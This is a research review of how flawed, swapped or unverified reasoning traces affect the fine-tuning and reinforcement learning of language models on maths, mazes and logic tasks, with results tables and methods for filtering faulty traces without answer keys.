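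Some fine-tuning was still necessary. Reinforcement learning alone scored 35.00%, but eight three-line traces with nonsensical sums were enough to raise the score to 69.30%. Across sets of up to 256 short traces, the best score was 69.8% with correct sums and 69.3% with incorrect ones, so the errors themselves brought no benefit.

The short traces probably taught the models how to present an answer, among other things. The model trained only with reinforcement learning wrote badly formatted traces, and the grading program accepted answers only in one exact pattern. With 32 attempts per problem, that model solved 80.1% of the test problems, and the other models' lead shrank to less than 10 points.

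The paper suggests that checking answers during reinforcement learning may matter more than filtering traces for correct steps beforehand. This is reasonable advice for problems like those in GSM8K, which have known answers and which the model could often solve already. Unverified hard problems lack both advantages, so the model can't recover this way on them.

Wrong answer keys are a poor substitute for correct ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examines earlier reports that reinforcement learning works nearly as well with incorrect answers as with correct ones. The incorrect answers in one widely cited data set came from the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zhu and Kang checked them with GPT-5 Pro and other tests and removed 16.4% of the examples, mostly because the "incorrect" answers were right.

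Trained on the remaining 12,769 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than with correct answers, and no better than when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With random numbers as answers, it did worse than before training. The loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

This result is especially relevant to hard problems because the wrong answers were mistakes that the model itself tended to make. The reward therefore reinforced those mistakes. Answer keys made from a model's most common answer carry the same risk.

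Recovery may also be harder without reinforcement learning. Cho (2024), in *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, built a data set with an adjustable share of false reasoning. The study found that a model trained on this data could later regain much, but not all, of its performance.

### Practice at recovering from a flawed opening

Researchers can also start a model from a wrong step and reward it for reaching the right answer. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues tried this in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025). They had GPT-4o-mini write the first step of a solution with one subtle error, and Qwen3-4B continued from there. In one example, the first step gives the interior angle of a regular polygon with $n$ sides as $180n/(n-2)$ degrees instead of $180(n-2)/n$.

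The errors were in either calculation, such as a wrong sign, or reasoning, such as a misapplied rule. The team trained several versions of the model by reinforcement learning, using the same settings for each and rewarding correct answers. They tested each version on 100 MATH problems, first with no reasoning supplied and then with a flawed opening.

| Training | Blank start | Flawed opening |
|---|---|---|
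| None | 31% | 20% |
| No flawed openings | 41% | 19% |
| Calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| Reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| Both kinds of error | 41% | 24% |

The model that practiced on both kinds of error did as well on ordinary problems as the one trained without them, and solved five more problems when starting from flawed openings. With 100 problems, the standard error of that difference is almost 6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that they can't draw strong conclusions about the benefit of flawed openings. The difference between calculation and reasoning errors is even smaller, at two problems.

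Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the model by 10 points when it wrote the whole solution itself, but not at all when it had to continue from a flawed opening (right-hand column). With one wrong step at the beginning, the model failed more than half of the problems it could otherwise solve. A student that learns to make early errors would probably see a similar drop.

This method also differs from supervised fine-tuning on wrong traces because it rewards what the model writes after the error and doesn't train the model to produce the error. But it needs an answer key, so it can't be used on unverified problems either.

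### Inserted errors and a model's own errors

All of these results depend on how well inserted errors stand in for natural ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues investigated this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) by trying to teach small models to notice and correct their mistakes in multiplication and 4-by-4 Sudoku. They inserted one to four errors into a fifth of the training traces, following each error with the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They left the wrong steps out of the training loss, so the models were trained to write the corrections but not the errors.

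The models learned to catch inserted errors but often missed errors that a model made on its own. On Sudoku, a Qwen2.5 model recognized 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of those made by a copy of the same model trained on clean traces. On multiplication, it recognized 78% of the copy's errors but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original mistake.

The artificial errors looked like the models' real ones. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial errors at each point where a model had gone wrong, and at least 95% of the models' real errors appeared among them word for word. The difference must therefore be in where the errors occur. A program inserts them at random places, whereas a model makes them in situations that mislead it, and those situations are likely to mislead it again when it checks its work.

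This experiment concerns learning to correct errors, not the harm from imitating them, but the difference between natural and randomly inserted errors could also affect that harm. If a teacher's natural errors cluster at the same difficult points, they will average out less than errors inserted at random.

### Which errors were tolerable

Random errors that later steps didn't use did the least harm. Models tolerated training data in which most digits were wrong, as long as the correct digit was still more common than any other. A propagating error did less harm when it came late in the trace, or when the method was right and only a number was wrong. Both findings about propagating errors come only from Misra and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model.

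Early errors that spread through the calculation did more harm, as did steps that don't follow from the text before them. Invented formulas were worse still, and a model trained only on traces full of them did worse than it had before training. The amount of corruption also mattered. Li and colleagues' model lost little when a third of the steps were out of place. But in Chandra and colleagues' test, no level of invented formulas was harmless, and the model lost 5 points of its 6-point advantage over human solutions when a quarter of the traces were flawed.

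This ranking suggests that a developer with unverified traces should look for false methods and breaks in the argument before arithmetic slips. The ranking is less certain for the models and problems that developers care about most. Apart from Li and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, the students trained to imitate corrupted traces had 410 million to 2 billion parameters. Havrilla and Iyer expected larger models to be more robust, but the only test on a large model used random digits and rearranged steps, not false formulas or errors that propagate.

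The problems were also much easier than those for which correct traces are scarce. A GSM8K solution is a few lines of arithmetic, and most of its possible errors fit into six categories. A long trace on a hard problem can miss a case, apply a theorem without meeting its conditions, or rely on a plausible but false lemma. The false formulas in Chandra and colleagues' traces were mostly absurd, such as taking the cube root of a number of gallons. A plausible false lemma might do less damage than an absurd formula because more of the surrounding reasoning is sound, or it might do more because the student model is less likely to assign it a low probability.

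Long traces also contain errors that the teacher later corrects. In these experiments, only Wu and colleagues inserted errors together with their corrections, and they excluded the wrong steps from the training loss. In ordinary fine-tuning, the student learns the mistake together with its correction. A filter that removes every trace with a false step would also remove the corrections.

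## Synthetic tasks where every step of a trace can be checked

Most studies of imperfect traces judge students only by their final answers. Judging the reasoning as well takes expert graders, and even they often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. In synthetic tasks, a program generates each problem and its solution, so another program can check every step a student writes. Researchers can then measure answer accuracy, the share of problems with a correct final answer, separately from trace validity.

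### Search traces for mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and four colleagues at Arizona State University trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of open cells that it could visit next and gives each cell $n$ the score

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start to that cell and $h(n)$ is its horizontal plus vertical distance from the goal. The algorithm repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest score and adds that cell's free neighbors to the list, until it closes the goal. Each line of the trace records one operation. For example, "create 3 4 c5 c7" means that the search opened the cell at (3, 4), 5 moves from the start and at least 7 from the goal.

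The format comes from *Beyond A\** (2024), an earlier study in which models trained on such traces usually did better than models trained on paths alone. The advantage was largest with 100,000 examples or fewer.

The checking program replays a trace one operation at a time. It rejects the trace if an operation enters a wall, opens a cell that isn't next to the last closed one, or closes a cell that was never open. It also rejects the trace if the student's final path differs from the one the search found.

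The team trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. Some models trained on mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops, and others on grids with randomly placed walls, which can have loops. For each kind of maze, one model learned from correct traces and another from swapped traces, where each maze kept its own correct path but was paired with the search trace of a different maze.

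The table shows the percentage of test mazes for which each model wrote a path that reached the goal. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, but cave and random-wall mazes can have them.

| Training mazes | Traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
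| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the others on loop-free mazes. The model trained on random walls did much better with swapped traces, both on random walls (89.1% against 56.2%) and on caves, which it had never seen. Swapped traces also led to higher scores on random walls when training was repeated with a different random initialization (86.8% against 64.9%).

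Much of that gap may have arisen because the model trained on correct random-wall traces garbled its long search records, rather than because it chose worse routes. Averaged over the five kinds of maze, 31% of its traces contained text that the checker couldn't read, and most of those responses had no correct path. For the model trained on swapped traces, 4% of traces contained unreadable text.

It is harder to explain why an unrelated trace is so much better than none. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) gives two explanations for why written reasoning improves answers. The content may help, or the model may benefit from the extra computation it performs with each additional token. A trace from another maze contains nothing about the current one, but it gives the model more computation before it answers. The trace could also teach the model general facts about the grid, such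 as which cells are neighbors.

### Mixtures of correct and unrelated traces

Unverified traces are usually a mixture of good and bad, and in the maze experiments mixtures did worse than traces that were all good or all bad. Valmeekam's team swapped some of the traces in a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy on Wilson mazes was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half, and 60.0% with three-quarters. With every trace swapped, accuracy was at least as high as with correct traces. The team concludes that consistency matters more than correctness.

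The small arithmetic models that Wang and colleagues trained may help explain the dip. With 10% of the written steps wrong, a model first used its written step, then its predictions became uncertain whenever the step conflicted with the problem, and only later did it ignore the step. If every trace is unrelated to its problem, ignoring the content always works. In a mixture, a student can make errors by relying on a trace and can also lose information by ignoring it.

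When a problem was harder to solve without the written step, it also took more wrong steps before their models ignored them. If the same holds for larger models, a student model would rely more on its written steps on hard problems, so errors in those steps would do more harm.

### Word problems with known dependencies

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated the test on a task closer to ordinary mathematics. Two of the paper's authors had also worked on the maze study. They used iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems about made-up quantities. One of its problems gives these facts:

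- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea.
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. There are 18 + 3 = 21 manatees in the marsh, and each has 21 salivary glands. Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, so the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which becomes 14. The walruses in the problem don't affect the answer.

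The generator stores each problem as a graph showing which quantities are needed to calculate which others, and the checking program uses this graph to test a trace. Every quantity must be defined before the trace uses it, each step must use exactly the inputs shown in the graph, the arithmetic must be right, and the trace must end with the quantity in the question. The checker would reject a trace that added the number of manatees, instead of the number of salivary glands, to the number of ilea, even though there are 21 manatees and 21 salivary glands and the result would still be 14.

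The check's one gap is that it doesn't test how a step combines its inputs. On the hardest problems, 109 of the 1,735 traces that passed as valid still led to a wrong answer.

### Shuffled and swapped traces

Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems that needed up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23. In some training sets, they shuffled together the tokens in the first sentences of each trace and left the remaining sentences and the final answer unchanged. The table shows answer accuracy, in percent. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

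| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

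Shuffling 10% of the sentences made no measurable difference to accuracy, although none of the resulting model's traces passed the check. The shuffled block can't be parsed, so the trace fails even if everything after it is correct. The shuffling affected 21% of the tokens because it covered whole sentences, but most of each training trace was still intact.

The models also used numbers from inside the jumbled block. In one example from the model trained with 30% shuffling, steps in the readable part of the trace take the values 13 and 22 from the block. Both values are correct, and the model reaches the right answer. In another example, it takes a 5 where it needs a 19, and the error carries through to the answer. The content of this model's traces therefore affected its answers even though the traces were invalid.

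Swapped traces were a little worse than no trace, unlike in the maze experiments. The 81.7% average looks high mainly because many of the test problems were short. The model trained on swapped traces solved almost every problem of up to four operations, but only 37% of those with ten. On those ten-operation problems, the model trained without traces solved 58% and the model trained on correct traces solved 100%. On problems longer than any in training, the swapped-trace model was about as accurate as always answering zero.

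Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differ in what makes a problem unfamiliar. A new kind of maze changes the layout within a grid of the same size, while a longer iGSM problem needs more calculations in sequence, and a model can do only a limited number of these without writing down intermediate results. If so, correct content would matter most on problems with long chains of dependent steps, which include many of the hard problems that lack checked solutions.

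Unnecessary steps did much less harm than unreadable ones. Two models trained on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, needed or not, scored 68.7% and 67.0% on problems with 23 operations. Two standard runs, trained on only the necessary steps, scored 58.0% and 47.3%. The longer traces may have given the models practice with long calculations, but these models did worse than the standard runs on problems with exactly 15 operations, scoring 86.5% and 90.1%.

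### Right answers with invalid traces

Even models trained only on correct traces wrote invalid ones. On iGSM problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers had an invalid trace. This share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. Training for twice as long hardly changed it for the hardest problems.

About half of these invalid traces at 23 operations (384 of 750) would have looked fine to a reader who didn't compare them with the problem. Their format and arithmetic were correct, but they nearly always used the wrong input in some step. In 234 cases, the wrong input or the result of the step happened to have the right value, and in another 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. These coincidences are common when every number is below 23 and many are zero, so the 31.6% figure is not a good estimate for ordinary mathematics. The physicists' figure of about 16%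 for frontier models is more realistic.

The trend with difficulty is more likely to carry over, since it also appeared in the mazes. Valmeekam's team trained a model on mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, the model found a correct path 67.8% of the time, and 87.9% of those paths had a valid trace. On mazes that needed traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, accuracy fell to 16.2%, and 51.8% of the correct paths had a valid trace.

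Reinforcement learning with checked answers could widen the gap between correct answers and valid traces. For the model trained on correct random-wall traces, it raised accuracy on that kind of maze from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. By multiplication, that means the model got both the path and the trace right on about 46% of mazes before reinforcement learning and 39% afterward. For the model trained on correct Wilson traces, however, trace validity on Wilson mazes stayed at about 98%.

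A rise in final-answer scores is therefore not evidence that a student model has learned to reason validly. This includes the gains on mathematics benchmarks from training on wrong-answer traces, since nobody checked those students' steps in the same way. Invalid steps may not matter much to a developer who needs only the answer, but they matter a great deal in written proofs.

### Do the results carry over to pretrained models?

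Every swapped set paired an unrelated trace with a correct final answer. A developer can't build such a set without an answer key, and unverified traces for hard problems often end in wrong answers. In Misra and colleagues' experiments with inserted errors, pairing a wrong trace with a correct answer also did the least harm. The maze and iGSM results therefore don't show that a student can safely train on traces whose answers are wrong too.

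The models were also small and had been trained only on their one task. In an appendix, Valmeekam's team repeated the maze experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the search traces written as English sentences.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
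| Paths only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The team describes these results as largely consistent with the main experiment, because the model trained on swapped traces improved greatly without writing valid traces. But correct traces beat swapped ones on all five kinds of maze, by 23 points on depth-first mazes and 15 on caves, and swapped traces did worse than paths alone on four of the five. The benefit of unrelated traces seems to have disappeared once the model could learn the task without any trace.

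The two experiments differ in model size, trace format and pretraining, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. The team also notes that Qwen may already have been trained on mazes. The Qwen experiment is still more relevant to developers, who nearly always start from a pretrained model. Its result also agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that training a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematical traces filled with steps from other problems made it worse than it was before.

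Results on question answering are mixed. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about short texts. Each trace named the question type and quoted the relevant facts. In the incorrect traces, both were wrong, but the final answer was correct. Kambhampati is also an author of the maze and iGSM papers, so the three studies are not fully independent.

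Training on correct traces led to higher accuracy than training on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons, and to lower accuracy in the other three. On questions about overlapping dates, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% with incorrect traces and 52.9% with correct ones, while the larger Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.3% with incorrect traces and 82.0% with correct ones. Training on answers alone beat training with correct traces in five of the seven comparisons, which suggests that these questions require little written reasoning and are therefore a poor guide to problems that require more.

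When pretrained models do need written steps, the content of those steps matters. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested open models on problems whose answer is the combined result of a sequence of operations. Replacing the models' reasoning with filler text of the same length reduced their accuracy to the baseline. On a retrieval task, the same change lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 2 percentage points at length 4 and by 80 points at length 16.

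Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo-3 on addition after supervised fine-tuning, after further training with DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Traces from the final model led to more correct answers than traces from the two earlier ones, whichever model was given them. Blocking the final model's attention to its statements about carried digits changed its later predictions more than blocking its attention to random statements did.

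Even error-free traces do not always teach a model a search procedure. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a language model trained on traces written by solver programs improved from 31% to 99% on ciphers. On puzzles about manipulating bits, it improved from 8% to only 68%, although the solver got 99%. The gap between model and solver was even wider on cryptarithms, puzzles in which symbols stand for digits.

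Researchers disagree about how much studies of small models reveal about newer ones. Kambhampati's group argues in *Position* (2025) that people should not treat the text a model writes before its answer as a record of thinking. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), William Merrill, who had found that strings of dots could replace written reasoning on some tasks, agreed that nothing guarantees a trace will be meaningful. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed critical studies of AI reasoning from the previous summer, and attributed the results of Apple's experiments to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. All the researchers interviewed accepted that failures found in smaller open models may not generalize to the newest systems.

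## Which errors occur on hard problems, and which filters catch them

The tests with inserted errors suggest that invented formulas and broken arguments harm a student more than arithmetic slips. To use this result, a developer has to know which errors teachers make on hard problems and how to find them without an answer key. A filter also has to avoid false alarms, which have the most opportunities to occur in long attempts at hard problems.

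### Invented steps in logic problems

Some of the clearest evidence that errors change with difficulty comes from Boolean satisfiability problems. Each problem is a list of clauses, such as "x is true or y is false", and the basic task is to find values for the variables that make every clause true. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also sets harder tasks, such as finding a minimal set of clauses that contradict one another, and measures difficulty by the number of decisions a conventional solver program made on the problem.

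Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the errors in responses from three reasoning models to 80 problems, and a person checked a tenth of its labels. The table shows how many responses contained a fabricated result, such as a false claim that a clause was true or an invented logical rule.

| Solver decisions | Problems | o3-mini | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–10 | 29 | 3 | 15 | 19 |
| 10–76 | 25 | 15 | 16 | 21 |
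| 76–903 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 23 |

Ordinary slips appeared in only 10 to 14 of each model's 80 responses. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models sometimes make ordinary logic errors on simple problems but turn to fabrication on complex ones. That fits o3-mini well, but the other two models fabricated something in more than half of their responses to even the simplest problems.

The table also overstates the change because its counts are out of all responses rather than out of failures, so they would rise on harder problems even if the mix of errors stayed the same. The category is also broad, since a false claim that a clause is true could come from a careless check rather than invention.

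### Errors before and after training in physics

In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) audited a 7-billion-parameter student model, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, before and after fine-tuning. They trained it on traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B that reached the right answer, and its accuracy on their easier test problems rose from 39.4% to 58.4%.

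They then took the 20 of 80 problems that had improved most and had a language model sort the errors in every failed attempt. The table shows the average number of major errors per failed attempt.

| Kind of error | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Says that a matrix squares to −1 when it squares to 1 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Mathematical | Expands (2x − 1)² as x² − 2x + 1 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
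| Logical | Derives growth as z², then concludes z⁻² | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Code | Derives 1/4, then writes 1/3 in the program | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Three of the four rates rose, but the number of failed attempts fell from 1,499 to 493. Multiplying each rate by the number of failed attempts gives a drop of about 72% in factual errors, 65% in logical errors, 57% in mathematical errors and 50% in code errors.

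The factual category combines misremembered facts, misread problems and statements that contradict earlier steps, so the audit can't show which of these improved. The audit also covers only problems on which training worked well. Code errors can make a correctness filter reject a trace with a sound derivation, because the trace fails the tests if its last line copies the result wrongly.

### Are wrong traces on hard problems worse material?

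On problems of moderate difficulty, most of the wrong traces that Chandra and colleagues read had only minor faults. One such trace, for a MATH problem, counts the integers between 100 and 200 that leave the same remainder when divided by 6 and by 8. It uses the right method but misses one integer in one of six cases, so it answers 24 instead of 25.

Harder problems could produce worse traces just by requiring more steps, but length doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In Woodward and colleagues' data, the reference solutions to the hard problems are 1.73 times as long as those to the easy ones. If the untrained student made errors at a constant rate per line, its accuracy on the hard set should have been about

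$$0.394^{1.73} \approx 0.20$$

Its actual accuracy was 0.3%. The hard problems have several parts and give less guidance, so the student has to find its own approach. If it can't, it may guess, and a bad guess makes more of the trace wrong than a calculation error does.

The satisfiability audit is consistent with this, as is the contrast between MATH and Countdown, where wrong traces were much less useful than right ones. Wrong traces on hard problems are therefore probably worse on average. But the evidence comes from audits and comparisons between tasks. A proper test would compare the same student trained on wrong traces for medium problems and for hard problems of the same kind, with equal amounts of text.

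### Unfinished and looping traces

A program can detect unfinished and looping traces without understanding the mathematics. An unfinished trace reaches the token limit without giving an answer, and a looping trace repeats long passages. How often these faults occur depends on the model and the task. Zhao and colleagues recorded no loops in 240 responses, while models trained to write proofs can keep generating text until they reach the limit.

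The reason for removing traces that break off before the end is inferred from how imitation works rather than from a test of the filter. These traces give the student model no example of how to finish. If the developer adds the usual end marker at the break, the student learns to stop in the middle of an argument.

There is some indirect evidence that students copy the length of their teacher's traces. Woodward and colleagues fine-tuned a student only on traces that ended in a correct answer, but its failed attempts still grew from an average of 9,406 tokens to 12,477. They attribute the increase to the wordiness of the training traces. The student also corrected itself less often, 14.4 times per attempt instead of 24.2.

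### Fabrications

Some invented facts are easy to test. A program can try a claimed identity on random numbers, and a search can check whether a named theorem exists. An unnamed but plausible lemma is much harder to check because someone has to prove it or find a counterexample. Traces written backward from a known answer need particular care because the writer may invent a step to reach that answer.

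The evidence that fabrications harm a student model comes from the insertion test, which used invented formulas. Most of these were more absurd than the false lemmas a good teacher model might write. The audits show that fabrications are common on some tasks, but they don't measure how fabrications affect the student.

True facts could cause a related problem when the teacher cites a theorem the student hasn't learned. Imitation then trains the student to state something it has no basis for, and the student might learn to make such claims confidently whether or not they are true.

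Woodward and colleagues' student made fewer factual errors after fine-tuning, but the results don't show whether it learned true facts from the teacher. Reinforcement learning on the same problems, without any teacher text, also reduced factual errors, from 0.59 to 0.37 per failed attempt on the 20 problems that improved most under reinforcement learning. Much of the improvement after fine-tuning may therefore have come from recalling facts the student had already learned, or from reading the problems more accurately.

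### Broken and missing inferences

A broken inference reaches a conclusion that doesn't follow, while a missing inference leaves out the reason for a conclusion that may be true. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found that an unjustified assumption was the most common first error in failed proofs by Claude models, at 21.3%. Invalid bounds on inequalities accounted for another 11.3%.

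One of these proofs concerns 1,985 numbers with only small prime factors. It includes the claim that they contain enough pairs of a certain kind, and mentions an induction without carrying it out. When asked to check the proof, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted every step, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol objected only at the step after the gap. Strong models can evidently miss a gap when the surrounding text reads well.

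The experiments with borrowed steps show that broken connections harm a student, but they don't show whether missing reasons do. A true statement without a reason may be harmless if the student only has to reach right answers, but it is a fault in a proof, so a filter for proofs has to be stricter.

### Misread problems

A model can misread a problem and then solve its own version correctly. Checks on the arithmetic and the connections between steps will find nothing wrong. One way to catch the misreading is to have a second model list the problem's facts and question before it sees the trace, and then compare that list with what the trace uses.

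The likely harm depends on what the teacher misread. If it copied a number wrongly, the trace still shows a suitable method and resembles the traces with invented numbers, which did the least damage in the experiments on school word problems. If it answered a different question, the trace is closer to one swapped in from another problem, which did worse than a correct trace in maze experiments with a pretrained student. Both comparisons are analogies, and the physics audit doesn't count misreadings separately. Filters haven't been tested on either kind of misreading separately.

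### Arithmetic slips

Slips are the easiest errors to detect when a trace includes its calculations, because a program can redo the calculations. Slips also remain common after training. On the ten problems that improved most under both of Woodward and colleagues' training methods, the fine-tuned student made 0.60 major mathematical errors per failed attempt, up from 0.50 before training.

In the insertion tests, students tolerated high rates of random slips that later steps didn't use, so the frequency of slips alone isn't a reason to remove these traces. A slip that later steps use is more serious, so a filter should check how much of the solution depends on the wrong number.

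Correcting a wrong number in a trace may be better than removing the trace. A program like the one Misra and colleagues used to insert errors could restore the correct number and recalculate the later lines. But it would need every step to be written out, and long traces on hard problems often skip steps.

### Removing traces that branch too often

Filtering has not been tested directly for most of these faults, but it has for frequent branching, where a trace repeatedly leaves one approach to propose another. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b solve the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems and kept only traces with right answers. Students trained on the gpt-oss traces scored higher than those trained on the DeepSeek-R1 traces, by about 5 points for three Qwen models and 21 points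 for Llama-3.1-8B.

A language model then labelled the steps. In R1's traces, 33.3% of steps proposed a new idea and 62.0% developed the current one, compared with 22.5% and 74.6% in gpt-oss's traces. A proposal was immediately followed by another 53% of the time in R1's traces, compared with 34% in gpt-oss's. The student models showed the same patterns as the traces they were trained on.

To test whether this mattered, Li and colleagues calculated the share of steps in each R1 trace that contained words such as "perhaps", "another" or "alternatively". They removed the traces with the highest shares and retrained the students for the same number of training steps. In other tests, they removed either the traces with the lowest shares or the longest traces. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks when they removed a fifth of the data.

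| Student and output limit | All traces | Most branching removed | Least branching removed | Longest removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 32,000 tokens | 57.4 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 32,000 tokens | 49.5 | 51.2 | 49.0 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 96,000 tokens | 54.9 | 58.0 | 54.5 | 48.4 |

The comparison is convincing because every filter removed the same amount of data, yet removing the most branching traces raised scores each time, while removing the longest ones lowered scores by 2.9 to 6.5 points. The two filters removed mostly different traces. The longest traces probably cover many of the hardest problems, so the loss fits the earlier evidence that student models benefit from difficult data.

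A light filter is safer than a heavy one. With the 96,000-token limit, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.5%, its best result, when the filter removed a tenth of the traces, but 55.8% when the filter removed half.

The results don't imply that the teacher that branches least is always the best choice. Woodward and colleagues' physics student reached 50.4% accuracy with traces from gpt-oss-120b and 58.4% with traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Woodward and colleagues suggest that the gpt-oss traces were too short and backtracked too little to match the student's existing style. That student had already learned from R1, while most of Li and colleagues' students were base models without such training.

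The branching test used only traces with correct answers. A wrong trace that keeps changing direction would probably teach the same habit, but it may also contain a promising approach that a more direct wrong trace lacks. The filter doesn't require an answer key, so a developer could easily test it on wrong traces.

### How screening works without an answer key

The simplest filters are structural checks, which look for a missing answer, repeated text, an unreadable format or a quantity that the trace uses before defining it. They rarely misjudge these faults, but a trace can pass all of them and still be wrong.

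Another method is to sample several solutions and keep those with the most common answer, as Du and colleagues did in place of using answer keys. Suppose a teacher reaches the right answer in 20% of attempts. If no single wrong answer appears in more than 5% of attempts, the right answer will usually win the vote. But if one wrong answer appears in 30% of attempts, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win. Discarding every problem without a clear majority often removes the hard ones.

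For some problems, running code can fully verify an answer. A program can substitute proposed values into a satisfiability problem and check whether every clause is true, so Zhao and colleagues needed no stored answers to grade their models. This also works for equations, puzzles and constructions that are hard to find but easy to check. It helps less with a problem that asks for the largest possible value, since a valid example doesn't prove that nothing larger exists.

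Model judges can be used on any trace, but they are less reliable on long ones. When Woodward and colleagues gave a judge whole traces and correct solutions, it failed on traces of more than 10,000 tokens, often blaming errors in approaches that the student had already abandoned. They got better results by first having a model delete repetition and abandoned branches without rewriting anything, which left 5 to 15 steps. The judge still compared those steps with a verified solution, which unverified problems don't have.

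Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, check a trace step by step without a reference solution. The process has four stages:

- A model reads only the problem and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints.
- A model translates the trace into small steps and records which earlier statements each one uses.
- A program recalculates the arithmetic, tests the constraints it can express as code, and rejects steps that depend on later ones.
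- A model judges the remaining inferences one at a time, and then whether the conclusion follows.

Separating the first two stages makes it harder for the translator to leave out a constraint that the trace violated. On AIME 2025 problems, a program could check about 81% of the calculation steps but only 11% of the constraints, so the method still depends heavily on a model's judgement.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a model to label the steps of a proof. They had Claude models write each step twice, once in ordinary language and once for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Lean found the first step that failed, and another model decided whether the fault was in the mathematics or only in the formal version. The trained verifier reads ordinary language and doesn't need Lean.

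The training labels also contain false positives. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 flagged steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, without seeing the labels, and judged 13 in each class to be sound.

The table compares how well these checkers judge whole solutions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

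| Checker | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues' step checker | School word problems | Accepts 9.7% of faulty solutions, rejects 11.4% of sound ones |
| Four prompted frontier models | Olympiad proofs | Balanced accuracy 80.7% to 85.4% |
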